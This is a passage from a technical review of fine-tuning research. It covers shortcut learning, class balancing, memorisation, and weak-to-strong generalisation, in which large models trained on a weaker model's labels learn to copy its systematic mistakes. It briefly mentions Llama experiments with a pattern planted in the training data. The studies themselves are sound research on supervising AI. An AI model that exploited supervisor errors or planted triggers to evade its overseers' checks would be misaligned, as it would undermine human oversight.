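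With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. The researchers show the collapse only in graphs. The collapse also occurred on CelebA when they replaced ConvNeXt-V2 with Swin, an image transformer, so it isn't specific to convolutional networks or to text. Subsetting worked best on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%.

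Waterbirds, whose classes are less unequal, showed no such collapse. Subsetting did badly there because it shrinks a group that is already small. Only 184 pictures in the larger class, land birds, have water in the background, and cutting that class to the size of the smaller one leaves about 56 of them.

Subsetting and upsampling produce batches with the same average composition. On CelebA, blond people make up half of the average batch under either method, and blond men make up about 2.9%. Hair colour and gender are therefore equally correlated under both methods, so this correlation can't explain why one collapses and the other doesn't. However, upsampling uses 138,503 distinct non-blond photographs, while subsetting uses 24,267. Training length may also matter, because subsetting used less than a third as many updates if both methods ran for the same number of epochs.

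### How balancing can wear off

LaBonte and colleagues believe that the model overfits to the smallest group in the rare class, such as blond men, because upsampling and upweighting give each example in that group so much influence. If an epoch of upsampling draws as many comments as the CivilComments training set contains, it draws each toxic comment 4.4 times on average and each civil one 0.56 times. Over 20 epochs, those averages rise to about 88 and 11. Upweighting doesn't repeat toxic comments more often than civil ones, yet it collapses in a similar way, so the weight on each example seems to matter more than the repetition.

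In the worked example at the start, memorising the exceptions left accuracy on new comments unchanged, so memorisation alone doesn't explain why the model gets worse on them. A likely explanation is that balancing helps only while the model still has training errors to correct.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model has a bias $b$, which it adds to the "toxic" score of every comment, and a private weight for each training comment, as in the earlier maximum-margin calculation. A toxic training comment with private weight $v$ then has margin $v + b$, and a civil one has margin $v - b$. With $n_{\text{tox}}$ toxic and $n_{\text{civ}}$ civil comments, the smallest weights that give every comment a margin of 1 have

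$$b = \frac{n_{\text{tox}} - n_{\text{civ}}}{n_{\text{tox}} + n_{\text{civ}} + 1}.$$

| Training data | Toxic comments | Civil comments | Final bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsetting | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Civil comments cut to three times the toxic ones | 100 | 300 | −0.50 |
| All the data | 100 | 785 | −0.77 |

The formula contains no sampling rates or loss weights, so upsampling and upweighting end with the same bias as no balancing, but the bias changes differently during training. At first, the gradients from the two classes cancel and the bias stays near zero. The model then fits the toxic comments sooner, because each one contributes more to the loss, and their gradients shrink. The model still has errors to correct on the civil comments, so their gradients push the bias down. A new toxic comment has no private weight to offset the lower bias. If its wording adds less than 0.77 to the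 "toxic" score, the model will eventually classify it as civil, even if it classified the comment correctly earlier.

As in the earlier result, weighting examples doesn't change the maximum-margin solution, but removing them does. The calculation involves no shortcut feature, so unequal classes and memorisation are enough to produce a late fall.

### Memorisation or greater reliance on the shortcut

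The training losses are too low for a model that had only come to rely more on its shortcut, which would make mistakes on minority examples in the training set as well as on new ones. With upsampling, blond men make up 2.9% of the CelebA photographs drawn. If the average loss is 0.001, their average loss can't exceed about 0.035, so the model has fitted almost all of them. Its failures on new photographs of blond men must therefore involve memorisation, although the model may still use gender for photographs it has not memorised.

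The 2023 experiments by LaBonte and colleagues on CivilComments also count against the shortcut explanation, because the worst group was toxic comments that mention an identity group. These mentions are associated with toxicity, so a model that relied on them should do better on this group than on other toxic comments. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that LaBonte and colleagues gave in 2024, since toxic comments that mention an identity outnumber those that don't, by 17,784 to 12,731. Overfitting to the whole toxic class fits the evidence better than overfitting to its smallest group.

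The 2024 paper also proposes a compromise called mixture balancing to test the role of unequal class sizes. It discards part of the larger class, then upsamples the smaller class to balance the batches. On CivilComments, the best version kept three civil comments for every toxic one and reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, the highest of any method. On Waterbirds, a two-to-one mixture was best, at 81.1%. On CelebA, mixture balancing didn't beat subsetting but greatly reduced the collapse.

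The next experiment kept all the data and changed only the class proportions in each batch. This did worse than mixture balancing, as expected from the bias calculation, because only discarding data changes the solution that training reaches. Mixture balancing probably beat subsetting on CivilComments because it leaves more civil comments to learn from. Changing the amount of data can also change the number of updates, so these results support the memorisation account but do not isolate memorisation as the cause.

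More direct evidence comes from the 2023 paper, which retrained only BERT's output layer after fine-tuning. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CivilComments.

| Data used to retrain the output layer | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Comments already used for fine-tuning, classes balanced | 61.9% |
| Unseen comments, classes balanced | 80.4% |
| Unseen comments, natural proportions | 57.6% |

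If the model has memorised its training comments, a new output layer trained on them has almost no errors to correct, so balancing them achieves little. Balancing can work on unseen comments because the model hasn't memorised them. Leaving the unseen comments in their natural proportions doesn't help, because those proportions still favour the civil class.

Average accuracy was 92.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87.1% after balanced retraining on unseen comments. The lower accuracy would be expected if the retrained model labels more comments as toxic. Much of the collapse on CivilComments may therefore be a shift in the threshold between the classes rather than a loss of the ability to recognise abuse.

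LaBonte and colleagues also found that choosing a balancing method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choice as using worst-group accuracy on all three datasets with unequal classes. Overfitting to the rare class would also explain this result.

### A late rise on sentence pairs

BERT's late improvement on minority examples in MultiNLI also appeared on separate test sets designed to expose shortcuts. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for 20 epochs on two tasks, each with one such test set.

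Models trained on MultiNLI were tested on HANS. In its sentence pairs, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the first often doesn't entail the second. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that treats shared words as proof of entailment scores about 50%. The other task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Its difficult test set, PAWS, contains pairs that use the same words in a different order, often with a different meaning.

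BERT's accuracy on ordinary held-out data stopped improving after about three epochs on both tasks, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. The table compares these longer runs with shorter ones from earlier work.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base, shorter fine-tuning | 84.0% | 53.8% | 90.5% | 33.5% |
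| BERT-base, longer fine-tuning | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large, longer fine-tuning | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, longer fine-tuning | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Longer training, a larger model and more pretraining data all helped on HANS, but the gains on PAWS were small. Even RoBERTa-large did slightly worse on PAWS than a BERT model with no pretraining.

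The researchers attribute the gains on HANS to a few counterexamples in the training data. MultiNLI contains 727 pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the correct label isn't entailment. To test this explanation, they ranked all the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not have this effect. Pretraining alone therefore did not teach the models to reject the shortcut, and they had learned from the exceptions in MultiNLI.

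The Quora data contain only 247 comparable counterexamples, and the pattern that PAWS tests is also harder to learn. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but climbed slowly to around 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long on average and have a more complex structure. Late improvement therefore requires enough exceptions for the model to learn the pattern they share.

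BERT's loss on held-out MultiNLI data rose during these runs, while average accuracy barely changed. The researchers suggest that the model became less confident in its correct predictions. But its training loss was approaching zero, so it seems more likely that the model became more confident overall, including in its mistakes.

### Equal accuracy, different rules

Like Monin's small image networks, BERT can behave very differently from one run to the next. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. After three epochs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out data, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

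On HANS, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the models differed much more. Accuracy varied most, from 5% to 55%, on non-entailment pairs in which the second sentence rearranges words from the first. On pairs that swap subject and object, some models got every example wrong, while the best got 66% right.

Every run stopped after three epochs, when HANS accuracy is still rising on average, so some of the weaker models might have caught up with more training. But other evidence suggests that the differences could last. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, which found that those that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low loss in weight space with higher loss between them. Gradient descent could have trouble moving between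 basins, even with many more updates, but these experiments didn't test that.

The 20-epoch results are averages of five runs per model, so the late rise on HANS doesn't depend on a single seed. The standard deviation on HANS was 3.4 points for BERT-base, less than its 8.7-point gain over the earlier, shorter runs, and 0.6 points for BERT-large.

### Image transformers and pretraining

Image transformers can show the same late rise. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal and Li (2023) fine-tuned ViT-S/16 (21.8 million weights) on Waterbirds. Average training loss approached zero after 20 epochs, but the loss on minority examples took 40 epochs to level off. On test data, average accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs and minority accuracy after 50, and they saw no sign of overfitting.

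The 50-epoch runs used batches of 512 pictures, so they amount to only about 470 updates on this small dataset. LaBonte and colleagues trained on Waterbirds for about 15,000 updates. The learning rates and optimisers also differed, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the absence of overfitting in the shorter runs is only weak evidence about what happens in much longer training.

The amount of pretraining had a large effect. Ghosal and Li compared models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images, and ImageNet-21k, with 12.8 million. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds for these models, all of which had reached 100% accuracy on every training group.

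| Model | Type | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 61.7% | 87.5% |
| DeiT-III-Base | Transformer | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| BiT-R50x3 | Convolutional | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 66.1% | 76.7% |

More pretraining presumably makes the bird's shape easier to use, so a model has less need to memorise the exceptions. But good pretrained features weren't enough on their own. When Ghosal and Li fine-tuned all the weights of a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 68.3% when they trained only a new output layer.

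*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported that transformers did much worse than convolutional networks after pretraining on the smaller dataset. The largest transformer tested scored 44.6%, while convolutional networks scored 60% or more. The later version used newer transformers and no longer makes this claim. DeiT-III-Base scored 69.6% with the same pretraining data, which suggests that the earlier result reflected the particular models and their training more than a general weakness of transformers.

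Even well-pretrained models need enough training examples that contradict the shortcut. Ghosal and Li shrank the whole Waterbirds training set while keeping the group proportions the same.

| Training pictures | Water birds on land | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,795 | 56 | 95.7% | 82.5% |
| 1,199 | 13 | 87.6% | 71.7% |
| 480 | 5 | 86.0% | 60.6% |

These figures are for DeiT-III-Base with the larger pretraining set. The shortcut was equally reliable in all three datasets, yet worst-group accuracy fell by 22 points, more than twice the fall in average accuracy. This matches the earlier calculation with 100 and 1,000 examples. The smaller datasets also had fewer examples of every other kind, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from having fewer exceptions to the shortcut. In a separate test, removing only water birds on land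 also lowered worst-group accuracy. When 90% of those examples were removed, the worst-group accuracy of a convolutional network fell almost to chance.

### What could reconcile the results

The falls and rises occurred under different conditions.

| Training data | Models | Balancing | Accuracy on the hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | BERT | Upsampling or upweighting | Falls |
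| CelebA | ConvNeXt-V2, Swin, ResNet | Upsampling or upweighting | Falls |
| MultiNLI, tested on HANS | BERT | None needed | Rises until about epoch 10 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-S/16 | None | Rises until about epoch 50 |

Training length does not explain the difference between the two text results. Twenty epochs on MultiNLI with batches of 32 come to about 246,000 updates, compared with about 168,000 for BERT on CivilComments. The MultiNLI runs also used twice the learning rate, yet accuracy on the exceptions didn't fall.

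Class balancing is a more convincing explanation. MultiNLI's three classes are already the same size, so none needs upsampling or upweighting. On CivilComments, balancing raises accuracy on toxic comments early in training, but the model later loses this gain. Without balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments still ends low, but it drops less during training because the early gain is smaller. A model with a flat curve could therefore have as serious a problem as one with a falling curve.

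Accuracy on the hard examples also starts at different levels on the two benchmarks. On HANS, a model that has just learned the word-overlap shortcut gets nearly all the non-entailment pairs wrong. Further training can hardly lower its accuracy on them, and fitting the 727 counterexamples may teach it something about sentence structure. On CivilComments, a model given balanced training gets most toxic comments right at first, so memorising particular comments can lower its accuracy on new ones.

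If these explanations are right, unequal classes could turn the late rise on MultiNLI into a fall. A researcher could test this by removing most of the non-entailment pairs, upsampling the rest and tracking accuracy on HANS. The experiment would also need a run on the same reduced data without upsampling, to separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having fewer counterexamples.

All these learning curves come from work published between 2019 and 2024, on models with at most a few hundred million weights. Larger models could do better, because more pretraining helps them learn from exceptions, or worse, because greater capacity makes memorisation easier. In the 2024 experiments, LaBonte and colleagues compared models of different sizes, up to about 100 million weights. They found that larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the balancing method suited the dataset.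 With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments.

The more recent Llama experiments by Shuieh and colleagues include much larger models but compare them only after training. On one of their instruction-following tasks, larger models were not consistently more accurate. When the models were trained with KTO and 90% of the training data contained the planted pattern, accuracy was 45.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 33.0% for the 8-billion one and 41.6% for the 70-billion one. Repeating the same training can produce differences at least that large, as it did in the 100 BERT runs.

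## Fine-tuning on labels with systematic errors

In most of the experiments so far, the training labels were correct and the misleading pattern was in the input. Exceptions to the shortcut helped the model learn the core feature, because doing so could lower its loss on them. But when the labels contain systematic errors, a model that classifies every example correctly has a high loss on the mislabelled ones, and it can lower that loss by learning to predict the errors.

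Systematic label errors arise when a less capable model, the weak supervisor, labels the training data for a more capable model, the student. The student can then learn the task or reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a supervisor labels comments as toxic or civil and gets 80% of them right. Its mistakes could be random, or it could mislabel every sarcastic comment, where those make up 20% of the data. In both cases, a student that always identifies the correct label and gives it a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50 on the supervisor's labels. The table describes the student with the lowest possible loss on the supervisor's labels for new comments.

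| | Random mistakes | Every sarcastic comment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the true labels | 100% | 80% |

If the labelling mistakes are random, the student model can't predict them on new comments, so it does best by learning the task, though it can still lower its training loss by memorising individual mislabelled comments. If the mistakes follow a rule, learning that rule lowers the loss on both training comments and new ones, and true accuracy falls by 20 points.

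Copying a supervisor's systematic errors differs from memorisation because it carries over to unseen inputs and can happen even if the student sees each example only once. More data makes memorisation harder but gives the student more evidence of the supervisor's systematic errors. A held-out set labelled by the same supervisor doesn't reveal the problem, because copying the errors raises the student's score.

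### Weak labels for a strong model

The main experiment on this problem is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They asked whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model supervising a large one as an analogy. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

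They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label a separate set of examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for its accuracy. They repeated this with many pairs of models on three kinds of task:

- 22 language datasets, which they converted to two-class problems with balanced classes
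- chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best move
- reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred

To compare pairs of models, they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from the supervisor's accuracy to the ceiling that the student regains:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}}.$$

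A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, AlexNet, an old image network, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The researchers trained a new output layer on these labels for a frozen image transformer, which then scored 64.2%. With correct labels it scored 74.9%, so the student trained on AlexNet's labels had recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's score and 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. A student with a higher PGR can still be less accurate. A convolutional student scored only 60.7%, but it scored just 63.7% with correct labels, so its PGR was about 58%.

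In the main experiments, students almost always did better than their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

### A fall within one epoch

Burns and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the true labels during training. On reward modelling, accuracy typically rose throughout when student and supervisor were close in size. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. Some of the language tasks, on which the models trained for two epochs, showed the same pattern.

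The earlier theory of shortcuts did not predict this rise and fall for a model that starts with random weights. Here, the student has already learned much of what it needs for the task during pretraining. The first updates probably teach it which task the labels refer to, and later ones how the supervisor's labels differ from the truth.

Memorisation is an unlikely cause in reward modelling, because the student trains for a single epoch and sees each comparison only once. The same response can appear in more than one comparison, though, so the data may still contain some repetition. Students also agreed with their supervisors on new inputs more often than the supervisors were right, which is another sign of copying. A student that had learned only the task would agree with its supervisor about as often as the supervisor was right.

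To measure how much performance fell late in training, the researchers compared the final model with the checkpoint that did best on the true test labels.

| Task | Gain in PGR from stopping by true labels |
|---|---|
| Reward modelling | About 5 points |
| Language tasks | About 15 points |

These gains are in points of PGR, not accuracy. If the supervisor's accuracy were 18.3 points below the ceiling, as in the image experiment, a gain of 5 points in PGR would raise accuracy by 0.9 points, and a gain of 15 would raise it by 2.7. The researchers note that picking the highest point on a noisy curve also slightly exaggerates the gain.

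A developer couldn't use this stopping rule, because the experiment represents a situation in which nobody can supply correct labels. The developer could instead stop when the student does best on held-out labels from the supervisor. On the language tasks, stopping by true labels beat this by about 10 points of PGR, so stopping by the supervisor's labels captured only about a third of the possible gain. The sarcasm example would lead us to expect this, since a student can score higher on those labels by copying the supervisor. By contrast, a developer facing a shortcut in the input can stop by worst-group accuracy if some correctly labelled minority examples are available.

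### What the confidence loss changes

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying on language tasks by training the student partly on its own predictions. Let $f$ be the student's probability for one of the two classes and $f_w$ the supervisor's. The student's thresholded prediction $\hat f$ is 1 for the half of the batch with the highest values of $f$ and 0 for the other half, which stops the student from putting everything in one class. Ordinary training uses $f_w$ as the target, while the confidence loss uses a mixture:

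$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f.$$

For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first 20% of training and then stays there. Suppose the supervisor gives the correct class a probability of 0.10, but the student predicts that class. At the start, the target for the correct class is 0.10, which pulls the student towards the supervisor's mistake. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 = 0.775, which supports the correct answer.

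Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, the target favours the student's thresholded prediction, however confident the supervisor is. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. The supervisor's labels therefore have most of their influence early, before the student has had much time to learn their errors. This may be why the method helps, but the loss also reinforces the student's own early mistakes.

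With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the decline late in training. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using true labels instead of the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR with ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Students trained with the confidence loss agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. For small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

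Stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA, which also limit how closely a model fits its training data, did not significantly improve results in preliminary tests, though the researchers did not tune these methods carefully. The lack of improvement would make sense if the student were learning a general pattern instead of individual examples.

### Changing the mistakes but not their number

If the students fail because they learn a pattern in the mistakes, then their performance should depend on that pattern as well as on the error rate. Burns and colleagues tested this by making several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. They flipped some of the true labels, either at random or according to a rule, such as flipping the labels of the longest texts.

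| Mistakes in the training labels | Course of training |
|---|---|
| The weak model's own mistakes | Often improves at first, then learns the mistakes |
| Wrong on the longest texts | Learns the mistakes much sooner |
| Random | Often improves throughout |

A simpler experiment used linear classifiers on features from a language model. The supervisor could use only some of the features, and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. After training on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

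To make the copying as easy as possible, they also added a sentence to the end of each input giving the supervisor's answer. This planted a shortcut that matched the training label every time. The average PGR dropped to 0.2%, from around 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it dropped to about 5%, from around 80%.

Given these results, it matters how easily a student can predict its supervisor's mistakes. In the main experiments, larger students repeated fewer of the mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this. Their students had no particular reason to be good at imitating small language models, whereas a model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the mistakes. Pretraining may also have exposed the students to material similar to the test tasks,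 which would make the correct answers easier to recover than on a new task.

### BERT under random label noise

Earlier work on transformers had studied the random case. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, after randomly permuting up to half of the training labels. They describe three phases:

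1. In the fitting phase, the model learns patterns that many examples share, and its scores on the training and validation data rise quickly.
2. In the settling phase, neither score changes much. The model predicts the original labels even for the words whose training labels are wrong.
3. In the memorisation phase, the model fits the wrong labels through repeated exposure, so the training score rises and the validation score falls.

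With 30% noise, the validation score in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than without noise. This plateau was shorter with more noise but still lasted several epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered little. Without added noise, the validation score did not fall no matter how long training continued.

During the plateau, mislabelled examples have a much higher loss than correctly labelled ones. Tänzer and colleagues found them by grouping the training examples into two clusters by loss, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 90% in all their experiments. This method would probably miss many of a weak supervisor's mistakes once the student had learned to predict them, because their loss would then be low.

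RoBERTa and DeBERTa went through the same three phases, but a BERT model without pretraining had no distinct plateau. The researchers conclude that pretraining prepares the model to learn general patterns and ignore isolated exceptions. In a separate experiment, BERT needed at least 25 sentences containing a rare class before it began to predict that class. The same preference for frequent patterns could help a student model learn a systematic mistake that recurs hundreds of times.

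### When early stopping is necessary in theory

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student network that can either outperform its supervisor or fall back to the supervisor's level. Each input contains an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with noise. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. The hard signal appears as either a pattern or its negative, and both indicate the same label, so the supervisor, a linear network, can't use it. The student is a two-layer network that can use both signals.

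The supervisor labels examples with an easy signal almost perfectly but guesses on those with only a hard signal. The student can do better by learning what the hard signal means from examples that have both signals, because their labels are correct.

With abundant data, the student learns both signals before it memorises noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at a certain early point the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled, and makes almost no mistakes on new examples. Its training loss is still high at that point because its predictions don't match the wrong labels. In their simulations, further training lowered test accuracy to about the supervisor's level or below. They explain this decline informally but do not prove that it must occur.

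Gradient starvation may explain the decline. Once the student fits the examples that contain both signals, their gradients become small. About half of the examples with only a hard signal are mislabeled, so the loss and gradients on these examples stay large. On their own, these examples don't link the hard signal to either class, and their wrong labels can undo what the student learned earlier.

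With scarce data, the student relies more on memorising noise, and training to the end can still work. Let $n$ be the number of examples the supervisor has labelled, $p_b$ the share with both signals, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ the strength of the hard signal, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the length of each part of the input. The student fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and the result depends on

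$$Q = \frac{n\,p_b^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma^4 d}.$$

If $Q$ is above some constant, the student still classifies new examples well, which is known as benign overfitting. If $Q$ is below another constant, the student's error rate is at least 12% of the share of examples with only a hard signal, so it keeps part of its supervisor's weakness on those examples.

The simulations used $p_b$ = 0.3, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ = 0.35, $\sigma$ = 0.1 and $d$ = 2,000, with a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate.

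| Examples with weak labels | $Q$ | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Stays close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | Different regime | Almost perfect early, then falls |

The researchers also trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits, some of them very faint. The student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 training examples, 2.4 points above it with 1,000 and 0.7 above with 2,500. The rise and fall of this advantage fits the theory, but the students' scores had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.0 points over five runs, so the evidence is weak.

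*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) gives another case in which a student doesn't need early stopping. The student is a linear classifier that fits every weak label exactly and could reproduce its supervisor perfectly, while the supervisor is barely better than guessing. Depending on how many examples the supervisor has labelled, the student either does no better than guessing or approaches perfect accuracy. A student that can copy its supervisor therefore won't necessarily learn to do so, at least when the correct rule stands out more strongly in the student's features than in the supervisor's.

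### Large image networks under heavy noise

Recent experiments cast doubt on the need for early stopping, even when random labels are common. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. Photographs of cars, randomly labeled as cats or dogs, made up 20% of the training set. They then tested the networks on new photographs of cats and dogs.

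As expected, the test error of small and shallow networks rose as they fitted the random labels. The larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy only after they had fitted the label of every car, and further training did little or no harm. The main runs lasted 1,500 epochs. The result also held in experiments with cross-entropy (up to 2,000 epochs) and with other shares of random labels up to 80%. It mostly held when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, although some networks trained with squared error still visibly lost accuracy.

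Boncoraglio and Zdeborová explain how this is possible with a kernel model, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to the training inputs. The similarity has a linear part of strength $\mu_1$, which learns the rule that the inputs share, and a remaining part of strength $\mu_\star$. For long inputs, the remaining part acts like the private features in the earlier calculations, one for each training example. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, early stopping lowers the test error only when

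$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

The threshold is about 1.03 with 10% random labels, 0.83 with 20% and 0.43 with 50%. Above it, the private part is too weak to absorb the random labels, so fitting them distorts the shared rule. Below it, the model can absorb them separately, and its test error falls until it has fitted them all. At the threshold, training to the end gives the lowest test error of any model in this family at any stopping time.

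The number of training examples affects how much early stopping helps, but not the threshold. For one kernel, the map of this benefit shows gains of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The theory covers kernels whose features stay fixed during training. It does not explain why deep networks, which learn their features, behave similarly.

### What the disagreement turns on

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the wrong labels differ in how far a student can predict them.

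| Study | Wrong labels | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | A weak model's mistakes | Accuracy often falls within one epoch if the student is much larger |
| Tänzer and colleagues | Random | Accuracy falls after a long plateau |
| Oh and colleagues | About half of the examples with only a hard signal | Accuracy falls with abundant data, but not necessarily with scarce data |
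| Boncoraglio and Zdeborová | Random | Accuracy hardly falls in large, deep image networks |

A model can fit random labels only by memorizing them one by one. The harm depends on whether memorizing them changes its other predictions, and a large network may have enough spare capacity to avoid that. But spare capacity doesn't protect against systematic errors, because a student model can lower its loss by applying its supervisor's errors to every similar input. The 2026 experiments therefore don't show that a developer can safely train to the end on a weak model's labels.

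Capacity alone also doesn't determine whether random label errors reduce accuracy. BERT has far more weights than its training set had words, yet its validation score fell once it began to memorise, while the large image networks kept their accuracy. Unlike BERT, which was pretrained, the image networks started from random weights, and the tasks, architectures and optimisers also differed. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová didn't test transformers, so their result may not apply to fine-tuning.

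In the benign overfitting results, more weakly labelled data helps the student find the correct rule despite the mistakes in the labels. But if the mistakes are as easy to learn as the task, more data eventually makes the student copy the labels more closely, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues trained for only one or two epochs on reward modelling and language tasks, so their curves show the start of the decline but not where it would end.

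## What the fine-tuned weights and representations contain

A classifier that fails on minority examples may have lost the core feature, or it may still compute the feature but give it too little weight in its final decision. Accuracy can look the same in both cases. A developer can correct the weighting with a few hundred new examples, but recovering a lost feature requires retraining more of the network.

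Fine-tuning a deep network can change its features as well as the weights on them. In the two-feature model from the theory section, the features were fixed inputs and training changed only their weights, so no feature could be lost.

### Refitting the output layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, test whether the core feature has survived by replacing only the part of the network that weighs the features:

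1. Fine-tune the whole network in the ordinary way, on data that contain the shortcut.
2. Remove the output layer and freeze everything else. The network now turns each input into a fixed list of numbers, its features.
3. Take held-out examples and cut every group to the size of the smallest, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new output layer, which is just a logistic regression, to the features of those examples.
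5. Compare worst-group accuracy before and after.

On Waterbirds, the smallest group in the validation set has 133 pictures, so the third step leaves 532 pictures to fit 2,048 features. To limit overfitting, the researchers penalised the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They also repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results.

| Benchmark | Network | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
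|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | BERT | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The new layer receives nothing but the frozen features, so they must have contained more information about the correct label than the old layer used. Average accuracy falls because it counts the groups in their training proportions, and in that mix the shortcut really does help. The gains are smaller for BERT than for the image network, so the evidence for an intact core feature is weaker in the transformer experiments. (The CivilComments figures are lower than those in earlier sections partly because Kirichenko and colleagues took the worst of 16 overlapping groups instead of four.)

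In a second test, which needs no refitting, the researchers cut the birds out of the Waterbirds test pictures and placed them on plain grey. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on grey ones. Even a network trained with no exceptions to the correlation went from 38.4% to about 94%. Its scores for a complete picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-feature model also adds up its evidence, so in both models a strong shortcut can outweigh a core feature that points to the right answer.

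In the first version of their paper, Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted a new output layer to networks that had never seen a minority example. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. When the network had already trained on the minority examples used for refitting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached only 80.7%. They explain that training changes the features of the examples it uses, so those features no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group. This agrees with what LaBonte and colleagues found when they refitted BERT on comments it had already seen.

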